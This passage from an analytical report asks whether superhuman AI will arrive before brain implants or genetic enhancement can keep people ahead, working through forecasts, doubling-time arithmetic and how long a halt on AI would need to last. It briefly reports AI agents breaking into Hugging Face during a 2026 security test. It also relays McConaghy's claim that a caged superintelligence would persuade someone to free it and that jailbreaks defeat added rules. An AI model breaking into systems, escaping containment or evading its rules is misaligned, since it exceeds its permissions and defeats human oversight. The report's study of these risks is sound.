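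In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) considered which route would come first. He took an extreme case, in which scientists scan a person's brain into a computer and gradually improve the copy, and thought that anyone able to do this could already have built an AI. The computer would have to be considerably more powerful than the brain, because it would have to simulate all the brain's messy biology. Scanners good enough for the job would already have given researchers years of detailed pictures of neural circuits. To improve the copy, they would also have to understand how the brain produces intelligence. He compared the plan to scaling up a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, when it would be easier to build the aircraft.

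This argument is strongest against uploading and very close implants, and does not apply to a researcher using an AI system through a screen.

Yudkowsky also had more practical objections to enhancement. Regulators might refuse to allow the experiments, and even geniuses take years to learn their subject. The brain is also easily disrupted, so an enhanced person might not stay sane. And a treatment that raised an average person to an IQ of 140 would achieve little, because people that clever already exist and can be hired. To be worthwhile, enhancement had to produce a mind beyond any living human's, which is close to the threshold this report uses.

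Yudkowsky considered both routes at the start of his career and, without claiming to be certain, chose AI mainly because he did not expect enhancement to arrive in time to matter. He wrote that he might switch jobs if someone found an easier and safer way to augment people. He still expects machines to come first unless somebody stops them. If somebody does, he suggests using the time to amplify human intelligence, according to *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025).

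### Machines first, with people joining them later

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and Google researcher, has the best-known timetable. He predicts human-level AI in 2029. In the 2030s, he expects tiny devices in the brain's blood vessels to connect people's brains to computers, followed by the Singularity in 2045.

Kurzweil's dates partly reflect an unusual definition. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he defined the Singularity as the point when the non-biological intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. That threshold is much higher than the one used here. On his schedule, a machine could pass the lower threshold soon after 2029, before many people had connected their brains to computers.

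Kurzweil's timetable gives people time to connect their minds to computers only because it allows 16 years between human-level AI and the Singularity. Goertzel (2015) agreed with Bostrom that the gap would probably be much shorter. If it were two or three years, the devices Kurzweil expects in the 2030s might arrive too late for people to keep up with the machines. Goertzel, who was chairman of the AI company Novamente, expected in 2015 that human-level AI would arrive within one or two decades.

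In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a company that wants to deliver nanoparticles to the brain through the nose. At the announcement he said that smartphones slow people's access to AI and that the aim was to merge the phone with the brain. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that the company had raised $27 million, was experimenting on mice and showed guests a non-working mock-up of its headset. It plans medical uses first and a consumer product later. Kurzweil predicted the merging of brains and computers long before he took this job, but the job gives him a reason to keep repeating the prediction.

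It is harder to tell which route Sam Altman expects first. In *The Merge*, the 2017 blog post that Torres criticised, Altman wrote that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the date between 2025 and 2075, but he gave no date of his own. The guesses covered three different events: people merging with machines, AI surpassing people, and a genetically enhanced species surpassing them. Because the range is so wide and the events are so different, it gives almost no indication of which will come first.

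Altman thought the merge had already begun, because phones controlled what people did and search engines determined what they thought. By that definition, the human-machine route was under way in 2017, though none of his examples made anyone better at research. He feared that without a merger people might be only a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. He favoured a merger because he thought two species that both wanted to be dominant would come into conflict.

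Altman has been more specific about machines. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*). Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. He wrote in a later post that the singularity would happen bit by bit and the merge slowly (quoted in TechRadar, *We are past the event horizon*). His company Merge Labs is still at an early stage, so if "the merge" means an implant, his own dates put superintelligent machines first.

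Altman's public emphasis has also changed. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them, according to The Nation (2026). By then many people were worried about losing their jobs to AI, which his company sells, so the statement is better evidence of how OpenAI wants people to see its products than of what he expects to happen.

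### Joining in time to keep pace

Elon Musk wants Neuralink to help people keep pace with AI, and he has treated this as urgent because he expects AI to improve quickly. But his own predictions do not put implants for the general public ahead of AI that is smarter than humans. In 2017 he told the writer Tim Urban that people without disabilities might be using an implant in eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027. In April 2024 he predicted that AI would be smarter than the smartest human, probably within two years.

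Neither forecast has done well. AI was still worse than people at open-ended research in 2026, and Neuralink's LINK trial admits only people severely paralysed by ALS. Neuralink could begin selling the device to patients, and only to them, in the first half of 2030 if every participant in the trial has an implant by January 2027, the company waits for the full 24 months of results, and the FDA's review then takes 12 to 18 months. A version for healthy people would need its own trials.

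Musk has a financial stake in both outcomes, since he also founded the AI company xAI. His donations helped spread the worry about machines too. Brundage notes that Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research, $1.5 million of which would go towards a centre led by Bostrom.

The engineer Trent McConaghy has made the fullest case for speeding up the human side. His slides, *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, call the proposal "bci/acc", short for accelerating BCIs. He first rejects other responses to superhuman AI. He argues that people could not keep it in a cage, because it would find someone gullible enough to let it out, and could not slow it down, because nobody has "actual brakes". Rules added to a finished model would be open to endless jailbreaks, prompts that get round them. He concludes that people need a substrate (the material a mind runs on) that can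 compete with AI's.

McConaghy's plan starts with products people might buy anyway. Smart glasses and eye tracking would let someone send a message without speaking, or record what they see and find it again later. As people got used to these, they would want faster versions, and he expects that demand to win acceptance for implants or for optogenetics, a method that uses gene therapy to make neurons respond to light. If Western governments refused, smaller countries would allow them first. Each generation of device would carry more information between the brain and a computer with at least 100 times the brain's storage and processing power, until the computer did most of the thinking and, eventually, people ran on silicon alone.

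McConaghy's plan avoids one difficulty with implants, since the early products need no surgery and could pay for later ones. But he gives no dates for any step, and his argument depends on them. The market forces he relies on are also driving AI, which has no equivalent of surgery or safety trials to slow it down. He also assumes that the link between brain and computer is the limiting factor, but the best measurements suggest that people think too slowly to use a much faster link.

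The last stages may not belong to the human-machine route. If the computer did nearly all the thinking, it might do just as well without the person, and the result would count as a machine's. McConaghy would reply that the computer had become part of the person, as a bicycle does for its rider. Whether he is right matters a great deal to anyone hoping to survive the process, but either way the computer would be doing nearly all the research.

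*Humanity's Next Leap* also says that people will need a faster fusion with machines to keep their grasp on the world. Like McConaghy's and Musk's arguments, this is a reason to want the joining soon. Such reasons can attract money and talent, but they are not evidence that the joining will arrive in time.

### Doubts about both routes

Others doubt that either route will lead to a Singularity soon. In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued that a "complexity brake" slows progress, because each advance in understanding the mind reveals more detail that scientists have to explain. Goertzel replied that science often advances in jumps, after which much of a field turns to exploiting the breakthrough. Allen's argument is now a reason to expect AI first, because implants that join minds closely to computers depend much more on understanding human thought than AI does.

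Brundage describes three doubts about Bostrom's picture of a sudden takeoff. Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks using many separate parts, so there is no single place to improve it. He could not see how one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. This is an objection to one machine taking over, but the world as a whole could still speed up. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, found surprisingly little evidence that technologies improve faster when people spend more on them.

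The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested in 2015 that human and machine intelligence might both reach a limit as problems became exponentially harder. Computers might then match people while having much quicker access to knowledge, but by that time individual people might have quick access to it too. This is one of the few sceptical arguments in which neither people nor machines get far ahead. Bengio has since become one of the best-known scientists warning about superhuman AI, so the argument should not be taken as his present view.

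A more recent version comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would change the world over decades, as electricity did. They thought AI should be compared with people who have tools of their own, and expected such people to keep up with AI at tasks like forecasting world events. Kapoor later worked on the experiment in which agents failed to write a publishable paper, a result that supports their doubts about AI working alone. The doubling in the speed of progress on well-specified tasks at Anthropic is evidence against such slow change, at least inside AI companies.

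### What forecasters are asked to predict

Surveys of AI researchers give very different dates depending on the question. The survey Bostrom cited in 2014 gave a 50 per cent chance by 2050 of a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts, the research group that Grace leads, used a much higher standard in late 2023, when it asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

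The group also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the answers should have been close. But the researchers' combined forecast for occupations reached 50 per cent only in 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. Forecasts that depend so much on how the question is worded are a poor basis for deciding which route will come first.

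Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, has separate questions about a weaker and a stronger kind of general AI. The weaker kind must do well on a school maths exam and learn an old video game, among other things. The stronger kind must pass a two-hour conversation test and assemble a complicated model car, and forecasters have predicted that it will arrive several years later. A machine could transform research without being able to build a model car, so the Singularity might start before the stronger kind arrives, even if the forecast for it is correct.

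In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters estimated when general AI would arrive, with Nick Bostrom as the judge of whether it had. Those with strong records gave it roughly a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2100. They made these forecasts before ChatGPT came out, so the forecasts are more useful as an example of how to settle a vague question than as a guide to the date.

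The AI Futures Project's forecasts come closest to the threshold used here because they cover the automation of AI research. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, an AI system matches the best programmers in early 2027, and superintelligence follows within about a year. The project's forecasters have revised their dates several times since. Their first milestone covers only coding, the part of AI research in which machines are already strongest, so the speed of the later steps depends heavily on how quickly AI learns to choose good research questions.

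There seems to be no comparable survey of when an implant will make a healthy person a better researcher than anyone without one, only the opinions of individuals. One contributor to *We have to upgrade*, an online discussion, left a doctorate in neuroscience after concluding that the advance they had hoped for was about 75 years away, not 15 to 30. They moved into machine learning, and their estimate for strong AI eventually fell to between one and five years. One person's change of career is weak evidence, but this person had worked in both fields and made some personal sacrifice to switch.

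Without such a survey, nobody can compare forecasts for the two routes to see which is expected first. Asking the same people about both would be especially useful, because a forecaster who expects fast progress in AI should also expect some of that progress to carry over to implants.

### How earlier predictions have turned out

| Forecaster and year | Prediction | Date given | At the end of 2026 |
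|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not | By 2000 | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Still open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | The Singularity | 2021 | Wrong |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Hardware to match the brain | 2004 to 2024 | Right |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Still open |
| Musk, 2017 | Implants for people without disabilities | 2025 to 2027 | Very unlikely |

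Yudkowsky's date came from an early essay, parts of which he later withdrew. Goertzel quotes its reasoning. Computers double in speed every two years, so once AI systems do the research, they should double in speed every two years of their own time. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. This argument is the runaway equation with r equal to 2, because it assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of thought. It also assumes that chip factories would speed up along with the machines designing the chips. Yudkowsky allowed in the same essay that the first greater intelligence might be an enhanced human.

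Bostrom's hardware forecast, the one clear success in the table, extended a trend that engineers had been measuring for decades. The failed forecasts all required a guess about how to get from a measured trend to a new kind of mind or product. METR's time horizons and the number of neurons researchers can record are also measured trends, but predicting a date for the Singularity from either requires the same kind of guess.

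Vinge died in 2024 with his forecast still undecided. He was right that the Singularity would not come before 2005, and he would have been surprised only if it came after 2030, which is four years away. If he had thought every year from 2005 to 2030 equally likely, he would have given about an 85 per cent chance of a Singularity by the end of 2026, and none has occurred. However, he did not say how he spread his expectations over the period, and AI has improved faster in the last few years than earlier in the period.

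## What would have to happen for the human-machine route to come first

A person with a brain implant could reach the threshold before a machine only if implants improved many times faster than they ever have or AI progress nearly stopped. Much less would have to change for people who work with AI through a screen, because each better model also makes them more capable. But they would have to reach the threshold before AI can work as well without them.

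### The race as arithmetic

If a technology doubles at regular intervals, the time it takes to reach a target is:

years = doubling time × log₂(target / present)

The logarithm counts the doublings. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, and a possible target is a million, a figure from *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt), who works on ways to make people more intelligent. He thinks a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million connections. Long-range wiring fills about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests to him that fast communication between distant areas matters a great deal for thought.

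Getting from 1,024 to a million takes about ten doublings:

| Doubling time | Years to a million electrodes |
|---|---|
| 7.4 years, the original estimate for neural recording | 73 |
| 3.6 years, the fastest estimate for electrodes | 36 |
| 2 years, roughly the rate for microscopes | 20 |
| 1 year, faster than any of these estimates | 10 |

Estimates of the doubling time differ mainly because people fit the curve differently. xcorr gave more weight to large recent recordings, which cut the doubling time to 4.5 years, and then allowed the growth rate to increase, which cut it to 3.6. Ian Stevenson, who had published the original estimate, redid the analysis and got between 4.5 and 5.6 years. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* still gives about seven years. If growth keeps speeding up, a fixed doubling time is too pessimistic, and xcorr's curve reaches a million neurons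 by 2045.

For AI, the current figure is METR's spring 2026 estimate that Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours. A horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings away. That would take 28 months at four months a doubling, or 49 months at METR's older rate of seven months, so AI would get there between the summer of 2028 and the spring of 2030. AI would also get there in the summer of 2028 if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from the working week that the best models could manage by November.

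For implants to reach a million electrodes in 28 months, the number of electrodes would have to double every 2.8 months, about 15 times as fast as the fastest estimated rate.

Either target could be reached without a Singularity. A million electrodes might give a paralysed person excellent control of her body without making her a better researcher. An AI that completes half of METR's tidy year-long tasks might still choose poor research questions. Adding electrodes may also bring diminishing benefits. Musacchio explains that when Stevenson and Kording used some neurons to predict the firing of others, accuracy rose only with the logarithm of the number recorded. If the usefulness of an implant follows the same pattern, going from a thousand electrodes to a million would add only as much as going from one to a thousand.

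Both trends could also stop. AI developers may run short of chips or data, and electrodes displace the tissue around them, which limits how many a brain can hold. tsvibt adds that current electrodes kill more neurons than they record.

A new method could also skip many doublings at once. In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, Merge Labs co-founder Sumner Norman says ultrasound can image deep into the brain at a resolution of 100 microns (0.1 millimetres). A cube of tissue one centimetre across contains a million cubes of that size. But each would hold dozens of neurons, and Merge Labs has yet to show that it can follow their activity quickly enough.

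The target might also be lower than a million connections. tsvibt suggests linking two people's brains through electrodes, which he thinks might need only about a hundredth as many. He argues that neurons can already work with other neurons, whereas programmers don't know how to write code that would be useful to a brain. Ten thousand connections are 3.3 doublings away, or about 12 years at one doubling every 3.6 years. He is not sure that two linked people would be much better at hard problems, though, and the machine in such a link would only carry signals.

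This calculation does not apply to people who work with AI through a screen, since they need no electrodes. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher and an AI together pass the threshold when the AI can do tasks that take 160 hours, or about a month of work, and that the AI alone passes it at 2,000 hours. The gap is about 3.6 doublings, so the pair would pass the threshold about 15 months earlier than the AI alone at the faster rate, and about 25 months earlier at the slower rate. The lead would be smaller if the person added little, or if AI developed good research judgement suddenly.

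### Delays that the trends leave out

The trend in neural recording comes mostly from laboratory animals, and people benefit later. Musacchio describes an experiment that used more than 6,000 recording sites in a single mouse, though not all at once. The AI trend involves less of this delay because METR measures finished models that can be used immediately.

Human trials are slow because some harms take years to appear. People in Neuralink's first trial spend 18 months in the main study and then another five years in follow-up, according to ALS News Today's *Trial of brain-computer interface device for ALS now enrolling*. The company can design its next implant in the meantime, but it won't know how the current one ages until the follow-up is well advanced. Paradromics started human trials only in 2026 and is still running an early feasibility study. Until late October, it could accept only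 people who lived within four hours' drive of a participating clinic.

Other countries may move faster. TechRadar's *Neuralink just got FDA approval to a launch a trial* reports that the Chinese government wants brain-computer interfaces on the market as soon as possible and that one implant is already on sale there. The implant helps people with impaired movement control a robotic glove, so it is still a medical device and far from one that improves thinking.

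Merge Labs has further to go. It will probably need a gene therapy to get its proteins into neurons, and Core Memory reports that no existing therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Making enough of a therapy for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Alex Blania, another co-founder, expects the work to take "many years", and the company will begin with patients.

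Since every new implant needs operations and follow-up, the size of each improvement matters as much as the doubling time. Suppose a generation of implants takes four years to develop and test. If each has twice as many electrodes as the last, going from about 1,000 electrodes to a million takes ten generations, or 40 years. If each has ten times as many, it takes three, or 12 years. For the human-machine route to come first, an implant company would therefore have to take much bigger steps between devices, which would also make each new device riskier for the volunteers.

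The time needed to set up an implant for each user may shrink. According to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, Neuralink moved a decoder trained on one participant to another while leaving 99 per cent of its parameters unchanged. The transferred decoder still did better than the second person's existing one. The company itself reported this single transfer, which involved cursor control. Nobody knows how long a person would need to learn to reason with a device, because no such device exists.

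Even if somebody finished a design today, it might need two years for animal tests and permission, one for surgery, recovery and training, and two more for the enhanced person to produce research that sped up the next generation. These guesses are fairly optimistic, and they add up to five years. By then, AI would have passed a 2,000-hour time horizon if it improved at either of METR's rates.

One enhanced researcher may also be too few. The second half of the threshold requires her to speed up the development of her successor, and one brilliant person in a field of thousands might not do so noticeably. A company can copy its best AI model as soon as training ends, but every additional enhanced person needs an operation.

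### How each route speeds up the other

Progress on implants depends partly on AI. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI expects AI to speed up the bioengineering, neuroscience and device design behind a new interface, and to infer what a user intends from limited and noisy signals. The second expectation is well founded, because better decoders have already improved cursor control more than extra electrodes have.

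But AI cannot make a wound heal faster or shorten a two-year follow-up. If design takes two years of a six-year cycle and testing in animals and people takes the other four, an AI that did the design instantly would make the cycle only 1.5 times as fast. AI could help more by getting the design right the first time, because each failed device means repeating the whole cycle.

To help implants catch up, an AI would have to work out how to connect a computer to human reasoning. An AI that could do this would have to be extremely good at research, perhaps good enough to reach the threshold itself. The human-machine route could still come first if the AI were brilliant at biology but poor at improving AI. That is possible, but so far AI has improved fastest at coding, which helps to build more AI.

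Work on the brain can also help build AI. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, considered nanoscale neural probes, sensors small enough to record what happens inside and between individual cells in a living brain. Nobody had yet built the kind he had in mind. He thought they would probably be necessary for copying a particular person's brain into software, because much of the brain's processing happens at scales smaller than a cell. They would also help engineers who wanted to use only the brain's general principles in an AI. The same probes might improve brain-computer interfaces and make people more capable.

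Eth wanted copied brains to come before brain-inspired AI because he thought they would be safer, and he had to explain why a tool that helped both would favour copied brains. His answer was that he expected the two to arrive at about the same time, so a few years' advantage could change which came first. He thought AI built without reference to the brain would probably arrive much earlier or much later, so a similar shift was less likely to change its place in the order.

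The same reasoning applies to implants and strong AI. Even if partial knowledge of the brain's data formats helped AI researchers first, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear on the If Anyone Builds It website, the order would probably stay the same, because AI is advancing quickly without it. AI helps implant research more, and could take decades off the time implants need, but even halving the 36 years in the table would leave 18. For now, neither effect changes which route is ahead.

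Eth also considers connecting AI to a person's nervous system, much as Brin imagined, but expects a separate AI to be faster. A copy of a brain, running on a computer, might keep up with that AI and would be easier to connect to one, but anyone who could make such a copy would no longer need the living person.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies paused some of their work in 2026. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after further incidents. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

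Pauses this short do little to help implants catch up with AI. Two weeks is about a ninth of AI's four-month doubling time. With a doubling time of 3.6 years, an implant with 1,024 electrodes would gain about eight in those two weeks. Other companies also kept working while OpenAI waited.

### Enhancing people while AI waits

Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen want a much longer halt, in which governments stop the development of superhuman AI and scientists use the time to produce people clever enough to make it safe.

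tsvibt wants many people whose ability is seven standard deviations above the average. On a normal curve that is about one person in a trillion, so probably nobody who has ever lived would qualify. He dismisses brain-computer interfaces in a single word, "weaksauce", and large language models with "no". His objection to support from software in general is that nobody understands human thinking well enough to improve it reliably. His standard is much higher than doing better research than the best unaided people, so something he calls too weak could still bring about a Singularity.

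His preferred method is germline engineering, which means growing a baby from a cell whose genome contains many variants associated with high intelligence. Scientists can already add up the small effects of such variants into a score that explains about 12 per cent of the differences in IQ. He rounds this down to a ninth, which makes the correlation between the score and IQ its square root, a third. Raising the score by 10 standard deviations would therefore raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

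That is well short of his goal. About one person in 2,000, or roughly four million people alive today, is 3.3 standard deviations above average. To reach seven standard deviations with the same amount of selection, the score would have to account for about half of the differences in IQ. Nobody has tested whether these predictions hold that far outside the normal range, and IQ is only a rough guide to research ability. Scientists also have to learn how to give the engineered cell the chemical marks an embryo needs to switch genes on and off correctly, which tsvibt considers the main obstacle.

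Editing the genes in adult brains would avoid waiting for a child to grow up. But many cells would not receive the edits, and many of the relevant genes act during childhood. tsvibt's optimistic estimate of the maximum gain is two or three standard deviations.

None of these people would have a computer as part of their thinking, so a halt used this way might not lead to a Singularity by either route.

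tsvibt accepts that some enhanced people would build AI, but he argues that more intelligence would probably still reduce the danger from it. Using a test that Bostrom helped to devise, he argues that few people think making humanity less intelligent would reduce the danger, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly right. He also argues that millions of geniuses curing diseases would leave less reason to build AI, and that cleverer researchers would find it harder to ignore the danger.

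The test gives good reason to doubt that the present level is ideal, but it doesn't address timing. When the first enhanced people arrived, the world would already have most of the knowledge needed for strong AI and, after a long halt, probably better chips. If even a few of them decided to build it, they could finish quickly. tsvibt concedes that very intelligent people can deceive themselves, and many of today's AI researchers know the warnings well.

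People working with existing AI would benefit immediately from a halt. If governments stopped the training of new models but left the old ones in use, teams could spend years learning to work with them, as Engelbart wanted, without a better model displacing them every few months. All the gains would have to come from better methods, since the models would not improve. The amateurs' win at chess in 2005 suggests that methods can matter a lot, but slow human work would still limit the whole job.

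### How long a halt would have to last

A halt that froze AI completely would have to last as long as the difference between the time people need and the time AI still needs. The table below uses 2.3 to 4.1 years for AI, the same 28 to 49 months as before. For each kind of implant, it adds the five years for tests, surgery, training and research. For germline engineering, it assumes five years of laboratory work, 20 for the children to grow up and five for them to learn a field and contribute to it.

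| What people are waiting for | Years needed | Length of halt in years |
|---|---|---|
| A million electrodes, doubling every 7.4 years | 78 | 74 to 76 |
| A million electrodes, doubling every 3.6 years | 41 | 37 to 39 |
| A million electrodes, doubling every year | 15 | 11 to 13 |
| Two linked brains with 10,000 connections, doubling every 3.6 years | 17 | 13 to 15 |
| Germline engineering | 30 | 26 to 28 |

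These estimates could all be wrong by many years, and they all assume that the method works. But in every row a halt of two or three years would be too short, and at the most plausible rates the halt would have to last decades. The shortest halt would be enough only if implants improved more than three times as fast as the fastest estimate for electrodes. tsvibt himself speaks of having "some decades". In 2023 Yudkowsky doubted that there would be time for genetically engineered people to grow up, though he did not rule it out.

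The halt would also have to be nearly complete. If AI advanced at a fraction f of its present speed, it would need 2.3/f to 4.1/f years instead of 2.3 to 4.1. To arrive after an implant that was 15 years away, AI would have to slow to between about 16 and 27 per cent of its present speed, or to between 6 and 10 per cent if the implant was 41 years away. Limiting chips alone might not slow AI enough, because researchers would keep making their algorithms more efficient. Governments in every country capable of the research would have to restrict it as well, for longer than most governments last.

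A long halt to ordinary AI work would also make brain research more important, because lessons from the brain could become the quickest remaining way to build a thinking machine. Enhancement would require scientists to keep learning those lessons. tsvibt warns that even a partly successful attempt to copy a brain into software could be a major advance towards strong AI. In 2023 Yudkowsky suggested exempting AI trained only on biology from a ban. Such systems could make work on enhancement much faster, but some of them would be studying how neurons produce intelligence, and somebody could use that knowledge to build an AI in secret.
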